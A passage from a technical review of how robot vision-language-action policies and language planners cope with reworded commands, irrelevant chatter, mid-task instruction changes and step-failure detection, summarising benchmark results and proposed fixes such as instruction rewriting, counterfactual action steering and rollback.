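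Adding a word to the action, as in "Carefully turn on the stove", gives an average distance of just 0.03, so under this weighting a policy that fails on such sentences loses almost nothing. A user would probably find that failure harder to excuse than a missed hint. PRIDE measures how much the text has changed, which can differ from how hard the new text is for a robot, as "Pepsi" and "pepsi" show.

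Kim and colleagues also divided the failures into wrong plans and poor execution. For each task, they averaged the gripper's paths in successful runs, then measured how far each failed path was from this average, using a method that allows for differences in speed. If a failed path was no further from the average than the most distant successful path, they counted the failure as an execution error. They classed the rest as "planning-level", and these made up 79.5% to 95.5% of failures, depending on the policy.

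No language planner was involved, so "planning-level" here means that the action policy itself moved somewhere else. The measure is also rough, since a policy that reaches for the right object, misses and then drifts away would probably be put in the same category as one that went for the wrong object from the start.

### Chatter around the command

People also say things to a robot that are not part of the request. For *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant words before or after commands. In a separate test, they asked crowdworkers to rephrase the commands. The table gives success rates for π0 on two LIBERO suites and for LLARP, a policy for moving around a simulated home and fetching things.

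| Instruction | π0, LIBERO-Goal | π0, LIBERO-Object | LLARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| One added word, such as "moreover" | 91.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| 3–5 unrelated words | 77.9% | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| 7–10 unrelated words | 44.8% | 84.9% | 60.7% |
| Short remark about where another object is | 55.6% | 85.9% | 46.2% |
| Crowdworkers' paraphrases | 78.5% | 89.7% | 83.7% |

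Chatter did more harm when it was longer or resembled a command. In one run, LLARP had to find a lid and take it to the black table, but the instruction also mentioned an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, and during the run it picked up objects including a box, a strawberry and a toy airplane. When a long irrelevant phrase came before "turn on the stove", π0 picked up a cup.

The LIBERO commands had no punctuation, to match the training data. One reads "nostalgia strikes after dinner put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", which a person might have to read twice. The figures may therefore overstate the effect of a remark that is clearly a separate sentence, although unpunctuated speech transcripts can look much like these commands. LLARP's commands were punctuated, and remarks about other objects still cut its successes by more than half.

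### Where the meaning goes missing

A policy that fails on "hot plate" may not have connected the words to the stove, or it may have made the connection and still produced the wrong movement. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to distinguish these two causes, again using the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

In their first test, the researchers freeze the scene, give the policy a paraphrased instruction, and record the action chunk it outputs. They then give it the standard instruction for each of the ten tasks in the same frozen scene and check which of the ten resulting chunks is closest to the first. Retrieval@1 is the share of cases in which the closest chunk belongs to the paraphrased task. Guessing would give 0.1. VLA-Adapter scored 0.675, a smaller VLA called SmolVLA scored 0.516, and π0.5 scored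 0.941.

So the movement usually reflects the correct task, even though it often fails. The contrast is most striking for SmolVLA, which completed only 4.47% of the *LIBERO-Para* instructions. An action chunk can resemble the right task more than the other nine and still be far too inaccurate to complete it. This also makes the "planning-level" label somewhat less convincing, because a run that ended far from the successful path may have begun with movement that resembled the right task.

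Yin and Zhang tested VLA-Adapter, in which a language model called Qwen processes the instruction and passes its output to a separate action module. They ran the system on both a paraphrase and the standard instruction. Just before the last block of the action module, they replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the standard wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%.

The swap shows that the damage passes through that point, but it doesn't prove on its own that the paraphrase's meaning had survived, because it inserts the right answer. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the meaning had survived. The researchers used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which Qwen's output shifts whenever the wording changes, then removed those directions from its output on the other two tasks. Although this only took information away, success rose from 55% to 90%, though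 over only 20 runs. In a separate measurement, removing these directions roughly halved the difference between the actions produced by the two wordings, while removing 32 random directions had no effect.

VLA-Adapter's language model therefore keeps the meaning of at least many paraphrases, but its action module can't use that meaning when it arrives in a slightly different form. This explanation is less certain for other VLAs. When Yin and Zhang made similar swaps in other models, the best single layer corrected only 10.5% of the difference in the actions in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, compared with 96.8% in VLA-Adapter. In those two models, wording seems to affect the action through many layers at once.

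### When the planner chooses the words

If action policies are this sensitive, a planner can cause failures by writing sensible steps in the wrong words. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, tested this with ten simulated kitchen tasks. A general-purpose model wrote all the steps at the start, and a trained action policy carried them out. A smaller vision-language model used camera images to decide when to move on to the next step. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 reword the steps. For example, "Open up the cabinet" became "Grasp the cabinet door handles and swing the doors open."

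| Planner | Success with original steps | Success with reworded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| Opus 5 | 0.346 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.325 | 0.329 |

Rewording Fable 5's steps lowered success from 0.392 to 0.350, and having Gemini 3.1 Pro write the steps lowered it to 0.325. Each rate comes from 240 runs on a single seed (94, 84 and 78 successes). If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two such rates would be about 4.4 points, slightly more than the 4.2 points lost to rewording. A paired comparison could be more sensitive because the runs share starting conditions, but it can't be calculated from the success rates alone. In the main experiment, Fable 5's original steps averaged 0.381 over two seeds, so the second seed's rate was about 0.370. Changing the seed therefore changed the success rate about half as much as rewording did.

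Gemini 3.1 Pro may have chosen different steps or put them in a different order, which further complicates the comparison between planners. Rewording its steps made almost no difference, which weakly suggests that wording was not the only reason for its lower score.

Rewording also had a much smaller effect here than on *LIBERO-Para*. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but one likely reason is the low baseline here, which left less room for a drop.

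### Rewriting the words and retraining the policy

Since the planner sits between the user and the action policy, it could translate every request into words that the policy handles well. Watts and Cui built a version of this for policies without a planner. They collected more than 5,000 phrasings, with scores for how well π0 performed on each, and had Claude condense these into 10 to 20 rules. One rule is never to change "plate" to "dish". Before the robot moves, a language model rewrites the instruction according to the rules, leaving the policy unchanged.

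On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, success rose by 16 to 27% in relative terms. π0 originally succeeded only 23 to 26% of the time, so the gain was about 4 to 6.5 percentage points. Some of that gain came from the rewriting itself rather than the learned rules. Rewriting instructions with the rules improved on rewriting without them by 23 to 29% on deliberately convoluted requests, but by only 6 to 11% on requests written by people.

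The robot pauses before it starts while the system makes two model calls, which take about 4 seconds in total with a small local model applying the rules, 12 with Claude and 20 with Gemini. Developers would also need to gather new evidence for each policy, because the rules describe one policy's quirks. Some quirks don't fit into a rule, such as the eggplant that should be called purple in one task but not in another. For π0.5 on LIBERO, a separate set of rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from the fine-tuning data but had no effect on other tasks.

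Moskalenko and colleagues used a language model to filter chatter out of commands. With an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the filter, the success rate of OpenVLA (an earlier VLA) on LIBERO-Goal commands with long irrelevant phrases rose from 18.9% back to its original 77.5%. However, the filter's prompt contained examples of similar chatter. The filter helped little with crowdworkers' paraphrases, where success rose from 58.2% to 59.2%. It also occasionally removed part of the request, for example by shortening "Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" to "put the moka pot on it".

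Another approach is to train the action policy on more varied language. *In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA that receives the instruction and a short description of the scene, including the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects. When every description followed one template, the policy succeeded 95.8% of the time on standard instructions and 77.2% of the time on paraphrased ones. With varied descriptions, the success rates were 97.4% and 94.6%. The gains on paraphrased instructions levelled off near 24 phrasings of each description, in tests of 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48.

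That number refers to phrasings of the scene description, not of the user's request, so the number of request phrasings a policy would need could be quite different. It is a little surprising that varying the scene description helps with reworded requests at all. Watts and Cui cite a study in which seven phrasings per task roughly halved a policy's sensitivity to wording, and they estimate that this kind of training had improved π0's results on naturally worded requests by 20%. Even so, π0 was the model with the 61-point eggplant result. The system of Yang and colleagues also needs an object detector, a depth estimator and a vision-language model running alongside the policy, and its two training stages took 207 GPU-hours.

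Kim, Trevithick and colleagues varied the language of the steps themselves. They described each segment of their training demonstrations in four styles: the movements of the arm, where the object should end up, a terse command, and conversational phrasing. With this training, rewording changed success by at most 0.009, compared with 0.042 without it, for the same number of training steps. Adding descriptions at several levels of detail, from single movements to whole tasks, gave the best results for every planner, between 0.454 and 0.492. A policy with both kinds of training also did better on a real robot that placed letter cubes on a crossword board. When the planner had to use phrases like "to the left of the B cube" instead of codes such as "1A" to name squares, this policy's average score over five games was 5.6, against 2.8 for a policy trained on plain descriptions of each subtask.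 The tasks were of a kind the policies had seen in training, and someone has to produce and check the extra descriptions, even if a model writes most of them.

Training on more tasks does not replace training on more varied wording. In *LIBERO-Para*, two versions of OpenVLA-OFT lost 32.4 and 33.2 points when requests were paraphrased, although one had been trained on four times as many tasks as the other.

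Yin and Zhang gave the policy a second text encoder, T5, which processes the instruction without the camera image, and retrained the action module from scratch on the standard instructions alone. VLA-Adapter's success rate on *LIBERO-Para* rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5, which had trained on far more varied data, improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%, and its success rate on standard instructions was 91%, down from 93%, until they doubled its training time.

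A small policy built around T5 scored 92% on standard instructions and 91% on one set of paraphrases, but 72.5% on *LIBERO-Para*. A score for robustness to rewording therefore means little without the list of paraphrases tested.

### Policies that hardly react to words

This sensitivity is compatible with the earlier finding that some VLAs carry on as usual when the instruction is gibberish, because the same policy can be sensitive to wording on some tasks and not on others. When Watts and Cui gave π0.5 deliberately convoluted instructions, its success rate fell from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data. On LIBERO tasks outside that data, it scored 52% with the standard wording, 50% with natural paraphrases and 48% with convoluted ones, differences too small to detect reliably. Only 5% of one-edit pairs on those tasks differed significantly in success, about what chance would produce.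 Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where training has taught it to.

Even outside the fine-tuning data, the best wordings found raised success to 66%. Language therefore still had some influence, although ordinary rewording did not disrupt performance.

The chatter results of Moskalenko and colleagues fit the contrast between the LIBERO suites. Long chatter lowered π0's score by 47 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 13 on LIBERO-Object, where a model can infer the task from the layout. UniAct, a smaller VLA in the same study, evidently used the words on LIBERO-Object anyway, since its score there fell from 86.5% to 44.6% when crowdworkers reworded the commands.

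Yin and Zhang trained VLA-Adapter on a real arm, using six tasks that all began with the same four objects in the same places. The model learned one movement and repeated it whatever the instruction, so it scored 0% with both the standard wording and the paraphrase. The version with T5 scored 50% with the standard wording and 40% with the paraphrase. Its score fell more after rewording, but it performed far better with both wordings.

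Yin and Zhang's modified π0.5, by contrast, did use its instructions. When they gave its main language input the instruction for a different task, its success at the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. Its score on paraphrased instructions therefore does measure how well it handles paraphrasing.

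## When the request changes during the task

Unlike a rewording, an instruction switch replaces the robot's goal with a new one when the robot has done only part of the original task. If the user speaks again while the arm is carrying a banana to the plate, for example, the right response depends on what the user means.

| The user says | Kind of change | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave that and wipe the table" | Replace | Put the banana down safely and start the new task |
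| "Actually, put the banana in the basket" | Amend | Keep hold of the banana, change its destination and keep the other steps |
| "Wait a moment" | Pause | Stop moving and keep the plan |
| "Forget it" | Cancel | Put the banana down and drop the plan |
| "Is that banana ripe?" | None | Answer and carry on |

After the planner identifies the kind of change, the software has to discard any motor commands still queued from the old request. The new plan also has to start from the robot's current state, so it should not begin with "pick up the banana" if the banana is already in the gripper.

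A robot may not recognise that the user has made a request. The robot in *VITA-E* (2025), which can listen, speak and move at the same time, switched tasks correctly in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, its vision-language model did not recognise the new request as a command, so the robot answered aloud and continued with the old task. CoBot, an older service robot, relied less on interpretation. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), its users could cancel the current task, insert a new one to run immediately, or schedule one for later.

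The robot also has to choose when to switch. *CIRRA* (2026) sorts steps into those a robot can abandon immediately, those it can leave at the next safe point, and those it must finish. For example, a robot walking between two tables can usually turn round at once, but a robot pouring a drink should finish or at least set the bottle upright. The researchers tested their system on a humanoid robot and measured how often a new request interrupted the current step at the correct moment. The comparison systems often put the new steps in the wrong place in the plan, even when they made the right decision about the request.

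### How well planners handle interruptions

Inner Monologue, a 2022 Google system, provided early examples of a planner responding to changed requests. In one run, a person changed the goal partway through and later said "finish the previous task", and the planner switched correctly both times. In another, a person said "please stop" and the planner gave "done" as its next action. The prompt contained no examples of either situation. The developers reported no success rates for these demonstrations and noted that such abilities varied in consistency. "Done" only ends the list of steps, so stopping a skill that was already moving the arm would take a separate command.

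Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) report success rates in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*. Four of the researchers directed a virtual household robot by typing requests, and the simulator paused after every action so that they could interrupt. This produced 484 utterances, each paired with a correct sequence of robot actions. In one exchange, the robot had picked up an egg and taken it to the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The language model planned to pick up the egg and place it in the pot, but the robot was already holding the egg, so the correct plan was only to place it in the pot.

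The researchers then tested two small models, GPT-5-mini and a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, because a robot has to interpret every utterance quickly and cheaply. Each prompt included ten similar examples from the dataset.

| When the user spoke | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| After the previous task had succeeded | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Before the first action of a new plan | 68.0% | 42.0% |
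| Between actions, after a success | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After a failed action, with others still to do | 42.4% | 30.3% |

An answer counted as correct only if every action and object matched the reference, so some of the "wrong" plans might have worked. Each of the last two rows is also based on fewer than 40 utterances. Using five examples in the prompt instead of ten changed the result for interruptions after a success by only two or three utterances, to 55.3% for GPT-5-mini and 57.9% for Qwen3. The drop from 74.2% to 50.0% is large enough to suggest that interruptions are harder, but results from these small models are weak evidence of how larger ones would do.

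Part of the difficulty is writing out the rest of the old plan. If a user notices that the cup is dirty while the robot is making coffee, the robot should wash the cup and then go on making coffee. Stoyanchev and colleagues let the models write "CONTINUE" in place of the remaining actions, which ordinary software filled in from the stored plan. Without this shortcut, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on interruptions after a success fell from 50.0% to 23.7%, and Qwen3's from 50.0% to 21.1%. Longer answers have more chances to differ from the reference, which probably explains some of the drop, but a planner that only has to state the change also has fewer actions to get wrong.

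The dataset tests interpretation without any real movement, but Lima and colleagues connected a planner, OpenAI's o3, to a physical robot with an arm. They asked it to "pick any tool I can use to screw with". The planner chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, despite a warning in the prompt that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. After the user released the stop, the robot tried again to pick up the screwdriver. The user then asked for the drill, and the planner dropped its old plan and had the robot pick up the drill.

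This is one episode, and the researchers did not measure a success rate. The planner also learned of events only by calling a function between actions, and it called that function irregularly despite repeated changes to the prompt. The researchers saw the effect in simulation with a second robot, built for farm work. If its battery ran low just after it set off, it could keep driving away from its charging station until it reached its destination. A spoken request would also have to wait until the current action ended. Lima and colleagues suggest making skills cancellable and monitoring events while skills run, or dividing long skills into shorter ones.

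The best time to interrupt a task may depend on the model. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-navigation agents by interrupting them after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the task. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded most often when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse earlier work. Smaller models did best with early changes. Robots may not show the same pattern, since a late interruption can leave an arm holding an object or stretched across the table.

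### Requirements that emerge one at a time

Users often add requirements only when they see a plan they dislike. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks. A language model proposes a written plan, and the test reveals a hidden requirement only if the plan violates it. Suppose the task is to remove wrinkles from a suit. If the model suggests an iron, it may learn that the house has no iron (a world constraint) or that the user worries about tools that generate high heat (a user constraint). The model then revises its plan, and this repeats until the plan violates no requirements, the model stops making progress or it runs out of turns.

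At the middle level of difficulty, each task had an average of about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The researchers derived these constraints from the tools that other models had used in their plans, deliberately blocking many of the obvious solutions. A plan passed if it met every constraint and language-model judges gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 on each of four criteria: feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. GPT-5 did best of the ten models, with 67.75%.

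Meeting the constraints was often easier than finding a plan that worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan violated no constraint in 91.2% of tasks, but only 34.5% of its plans also passed the judges. When the researchers listed all the constraints revealed so far in every prompt, the share of plans that met them typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested this way, so forgetting what the user had said was only a small part of the problem.

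User constraints lowered scores more than world constraints did. The researchers suggest that one preference can rule out many tools at once. For example, a user's dislike of heat rules out the iron, the hair dryer and the steamer, while a missing iron leaves the other two available.

*AdaPlanBench* is entirely in text, and the model carries out none of its plan before it learns of a constraint, so it can always start again from a clean state. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model handles a half-finished task, such as when a robot has already filled the steamer and can't start over.

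### Why the arm continues with the old task

Even if the planner interprets the new request correctly, the arm may not follow it. *DERAIL* (2026) measured this in five action policies: three VLAs and two WAMs (Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA). The researchers changed the instruction directly, without a separate planner, and discarded any commands left over from the old one, so neither a planner's mistake nor an old action chunk could cause a failure.

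The first test uses LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. Every run starts from the same state. The policy sends a set number of motor commands for one task, then receives the instruction for another and has 300 more commands to complete it. The researchers ran each of the 90 ordered pairs of tasks once for each number of commands before the switch.

The second test uses the CALVIN simulator. In CALVIN's standard test, the robot gets each new instruction only after completing the last one, so no task is interrupted. The researchers built their own scene with three coloured blocks and a button. They moved the arm part of the way towards one target, saved that state, and started the policy from there with an instruction for a different target. The ranges in the table show how far the arm had moved along a 30-step path, with 240 runs per range.

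| Policy | LIBERO-Goal, after 10 commands | LIBERO-Goal, after 25 commands | CALVIN, 9–15 | CALVIN, 15–21 | CALVIN, 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 13.3% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 58.9% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

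In LIBERO, π0.5's success rate fell from 90.0% to 34.4% when the timing changed from 10 commands (0.5 seconds) to 25 commands (1.25 seconds), although it completes nearly all of these tasks when it receives the instruction at the start.

In the CALVIN result, the policy never received the old instruction, so its failures must come from its starting state, in which the gripper is already close to the wrong object.

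Training data offers a likely explanation. In a normal demonstration, a gripper that is just above a bowl goes on to grasp the bowl. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, express the problem with conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction *L* reduces uncertainty about the action *A* when the state *S* is already known:

I(*A*; *L* | *S*) = H(*A* | *S*) − H(*A* | *S*, *L*)

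H stands for uncertainty. If every demonstration that reaches a certain state continues with the same grasp, both terms on the right are small and their difference is close to zero. In that state, a policy can then reproduce the demonstrations without using the instruction.

*DERAIL* tests which part of the image triggers the grasp. The researchers started OpenVLA-OFT with its arm partway towards a bowl and told it to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. When they hid everything in the camera images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20. When they replaced the live images with pictures from before the arm had moved, it never lifted the bowl. The sight of the gripper near the bowl therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the scene.

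The researchers also compared π0.5's internal signals for four instructions at two points in a movement towards a wine bottle, one early and one when the gripper was close to the bottle. Near the bottle, the differences between the instructions were still 90% to 95% of their earlier size in the language part of the model, but only 16% to 19% in the part that generates the movement. This result comes from a single movement, but it resembles Yin and Zhang's finding that VLA-Adapter's language model kept the meaning of a paraphrase while its action module failed to use it.

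The researchers call the failure "trajectory hijacking", a term that covers both completing a wrong task and drifting towards one. In CALVIN runs where the policy had begun the old task, only 14.6% of π0.5's failures, 17.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's and 1.3% of Fast-WAM's ended with a wrong task completed. Many of the other failures may involve drift, but some may occur because the arm is in a position from which the policy wasn't trained to start the new task.

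### When the instruction is to stop

The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move. They then ran each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks five times, switching the instruction to "remain still" at a different point each time, for a total of 50 runs.

The arm did not stay still in any run. In the first 20 commands after the instruction changed, the gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average. After 100 commands, it had travelled 41.3 cm and was 23.2 cm from its position at the time of the change. Even in the best run, it ended up 10 cm from that position. These results come from one policy with a small amount of extra training, and more examples of stopping halfway through a grasp might help.

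The robot in *VITA-E* stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials because its design can interrupt movement at the level of the whole system. By the Wilson method, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%, so the trials don't prove that the stop is dependable enough for safety. But they suggest that "stop" should go to software that can cut off the motor commands, rather than to the action policy as another instruction.

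### Steering away from the old task

*DERAIL* proposes a correction called counterfactual action steering, which needs no further training. At each query, the software asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and what it would do, from the same images, under an instruction that may be pulling it off course. It then pushes the action further in the direction in which the two differ:

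corrected action = target action + *w* × (target action − old-task action)

Suppose that positive numbers move the gripper right, towards the blue block the user now wants, and negative numbers move it left, towards the red block. The policy outputs 0.1 for the blue block and −0.3 for the red one. With a weight *w* of 0.5, the corrected action is

0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 − (−0.3)) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

The gripper still moves right, but three times as far. The software changes every part of the action this way except the command that opens or closes the gripper, which it copies from the target action.

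The full method can steer away from several tasks at once. It compares the gripper's position with the paths in the demonstrations of every candidate task, and selects the tasks whose paths pass close by. Each selected task *h* then adds its own correction:

corrected action = target action + Σ*h* (λ / *d**h*) × (target action − action for *h*)

Here *d**h* is the average distance from the gripper to the nearest demonstrated positions for task *h*, and λ sets the overall strength. With λ at 0.03, a distance of 0.06 gives the weight of 0.5 in the example. The researchers capped each weight at 0.6 in simulation to prevent excessive corrections.

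Steering raised π0.5's success rate in the 15–21 range of CALVIN from 5.8% to 54.6%, and π0's from 6.7% to 45.4%. The gains were smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, which rose from 5.4% to 13.8%, and on LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 rose from 34.4% to 44.4% after 25 commands. On a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, π0 succeeded in 22 of 80 trials without steering and 52 of 80 with it. The extra queries made each decision take about 1.5 times as long.

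The formula also shows that steering can't help when the policy outputs the same action under both instructions. If both outputs are 0.1, the difference is zero and the action stays at 0.1. This may be one reason π0.5 reached only 14.2% in the last CALVIN range, where the gripper is closest to the old target.

The full method also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere, with demonstrations of each. That is reasonable for a test with four or ten tasks, but a household robot may receive requests that nobody listed in advance. A simpler version needs no demonstrations because it uses only the old instruction and a fixed weight. It raised π0's success rate in the 15–21 range from 6.7% to 35.4%, although the researchers chose the weight by trying five values on that same test. A robot with a separate planner would have the instructions this version needs, because the planner wrote both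 the old step and the new one.

### Going back before starting again

Another option is to return the arm to a position from which the policy can do the new task. In *RoboThink* (2026), a policy that had carried out three action chunks of the wrong task completed the corrected task in 7% of runs. When the robot first retraced its movements, that policy succeeded in 91% of runs and a second policy in 100%. This also supports the view that the policies can do the new task but can't start it from an unfamiliar position.

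In some of these tests, only the language model had information about what the user wanted. It had to detect the mistake, rewrite the instruction and have the robot undo its movements. The two policies then completed 96% and 100% of the tasks. A robot can retrace its path to a bowl, but this approach won't work for actions it can't reverse, such as pouring a glass of water.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, trained a policy to go back by itself. Their model receives both the previous and the current instruction and predicts whether the gripper is touching an object. It then chooses one of three modes:

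- "Forward" continues the current task when the instruction has not changed.
- "Rollback" reverses the recent movement when the instruction has changed and the gripper is touching something, for example to put a box of cookies back.
- "Advance" moves the arm to the usual starting position for the new task when the instruction has changed and the gripper is free.

The researchers needed no new demonstrations. They trained rollback by playing existing demonstrations backwards under a mismatched instruction, and trained advance by drawing a straight path between joint positions. They tested the model on nine pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 12 trials at each stage.

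| When the request changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | SwitchVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Before touching the object | 40.7% | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| While touching the object | 8.3% | 11.1% | 50.9% |
| After completing the action | 10.2% | 13.0% | 68.7% |

On two real workstations, SwitchVLA succeeded in 95.1% and 96.5% of switches made while the gripper was touching an object, and π0 succeeded in none. However, the comparison favours SwitchVLA because Li and colleagues trained it to switch tasks in the way the scoring required, and the other policies had no such training. A trial counted as a success only if the robot first dealt with the old task in the expected way, such as by returning the object, and then completed the new one. A policy that left the object in a harmless place and then completed the new task could still fail.

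This problem affects the last row of the table less, because the robot had finished the old task and had nothing to put back. π0 still scored only 10.2%, apparently because the arm was not in its usual starting position.

Rollback is also the wrong response to some requests. If the user says "actually, put the banana in the basket" while the robot is holding the banana, the robot should keep hold of it and move it to the basket. But the training rule requires a rollback whenever the instruction changes while the gripper is touching an object, so the robot would put the banana back and then pick it up again. A planner that recognises the request as an amendment could avoid these extra steps, but only if it can signal the policy not to roll back.

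### Training on switches themselves

Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead. They first measured how well three policies could switch between LIBERO-Goal tasks. They sampled many points during each task and tried every other task from there, with ten runs for each combination. OpenVLA-OFT completed 25.2% of the switches, MolmoAct 29.5% and π0.5 40.3%, although all three complete more than 90% of the tasks without a switch.

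ReSteer uses conditional mutual information to find the states where the instruction least influences the action. Motion-planning software then generates a short path from each of these states to a suitable point in a demonstration of another task. If the gripper is approaching a bowl, for instance, the path might lead to a point where it is approaching a bottle. The policy trains on these new paths, then practises switching between tasks and trains again on its own successful attempts. This gives it examples of the same state with different instructions and different correct actions, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

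ReSteer raised the share of successful switches by about 10 percentage points in simulation. In a real kitchen scene, the trained policy switched 2.2 times as well as one trained only on demonstrations by human operators. The method relies on dividing tasks into stages such as approaching, carrying and placing, so it suits picking and placing better than tasks like wiping or stirring.

*DERAIL* also fine-tuned π0.5 on the policy's own successful steered runs from the 9–15 range of CALVIN. Without steering, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 23.8% of runs in the harder 15–21 range, up from 5.8%. Fine-tuning on the same number of successful unsteered runs raised the rate only to 8.3%.

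They compared this approach with their own adaptation of ReSteer, using similar numbers of extra runs. When the instruction changed after 40 commands (two seconds) on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time without extra training, 31.1% with both stages of ReSteer and 46.7% after two rounds of training on steered runs. With either kind of training, it still failed more than half the time. Each figure comes from only 90 runs, and Chen and colleagues might have tuned ReSteer better for this test.

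## How a planner learns that a step has failed

Even with the right request and a sensible plan, a planner must check whether each step worked, and every signal it can receive misses some failures.

### Four signals and their gaps

| Signal | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the controller | "No path to the target" | Failures in which the arm moved as instructed, such as a grasp that closed on air |
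| Success detector's verdict | "Pick up the banana: no" | Failures the camera can't see, and damage to anything the step doesn't mention |
| Fresh scene description | "Banana, apple, soup can, plate, basket" | Whatever the description leaves out, such as whether the banana is on the plate or beside it |
| Person's remark | "You dropped it" | Whatever the person doesn't notice or mention |

A controller error is usually reliable, but it covers only the robot's movement. Some grippers also report how far they closed, which reveals an empty grasp but not a grasp of the wrong object.

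A success detector compares the result with the text of the step, so it can't detect a mistake in the plan itself. If the plan wrongly puts the soup can on the plate and the arm does that, the detector should report success. A scene description could expose the mistake, but only if it includes the can's location and the planner infers that the can belongs in the basket.

A person could report any of these failures, but Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FailSafe* that OLAF and YAY, two earlier systems built on human corrections, need someone to watch the robot continuously, which is impractical for a robot meant to work alone. Most recent work therefore tries to improve the success detector.

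### Needless retries and missed failures

A success detector can reject a step that worked or accept one that failed. Suppose a skill succeeds 80% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of failures but wrongly rejects 10% of successes. In 100 steps, the results would be:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Step succeeded (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Step failed (20) | 2 | 18 |

The 8 wrong rejections lead to needless retries. If the banana is already on the plate, the arm picks it up and puts it back, which takes time and gives the arm another chance to drop it. After several false reports of failure, the planner might also conclude that the robot can't handle the banana and leave it out of the plan.

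The 2 missed failures leave the planner with a false record of the scene. Sometimes the next step reveals the mistake. If the detector misses a failed grasp of the banana, the plate will still be empty after the step that was meant to put the banana there, so the detector has another chance to notice. A missed failure in the last step, or in one that no later step depends on, will probably go undetected.

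Over ten steps with one attempt at each, the detector has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing no failures. If the robot repeats every rejected step until the detector accepts it, 2 of every 74 accepted steps are really failures, and the robot has about a 76% chance of completing all ten steps successfully. This assumes that every new attempt has an 80% chance of success, even when the robot repeats a step that had already succeeded. With no detector and no retries, all ten steps would succeed only 11% of the time, so even this imperfect detector would be very useful.

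The calculation also treats the detector's errors as independent. If a bowl hides the plate from the camera, the detector may make the same mistake on every attempt.

As a skill improves, a larger share of the detector's failure reports are false, so a detector that helps when the skill is unreliable can become a hindrance. If the skill succeeded 98% of the time, the same detector would report about 12 failures in 100 steps, and about 10 of those would be false.

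### Making failures out of successes

Training a failure detector requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created failure examples by turning successful demonstrations into failures. Their detector, also called Guardian, is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. It checks the plan before the robot starts, then checks each step by comparing images taken before and after it.

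The researchers made bad plans from correct ones by having a language model change an object or a destination, and by using simple rules to reorder, delete or insert steps. They created failed steps in a simulator by replaying successful runs with one step altered so that the gripper stayed open, closed slightly off target, handled the wrong object or left the right object in the wrong place.

They couldn't alter recordings of real robots in this way, and they considered image-editing models too unreliable about physics to fake the results. Instead, they usually kept the images and changed the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a carrot in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says to put it beside the pot. In other cases they replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing.

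The resulting dataset has over 36,000 examples, about 31,000 of them for training. The failures from real recordings include only mismatched instructions and steps with no progress, not fumbled grasps. The researchers therefore also tested Guardian on three sets of real-world examples that it had not trained on. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024.

| Test set | Guardian, steps | GPT-4o, steps | Guardian, plans | GPT-4o, plans |
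|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% | – | – |

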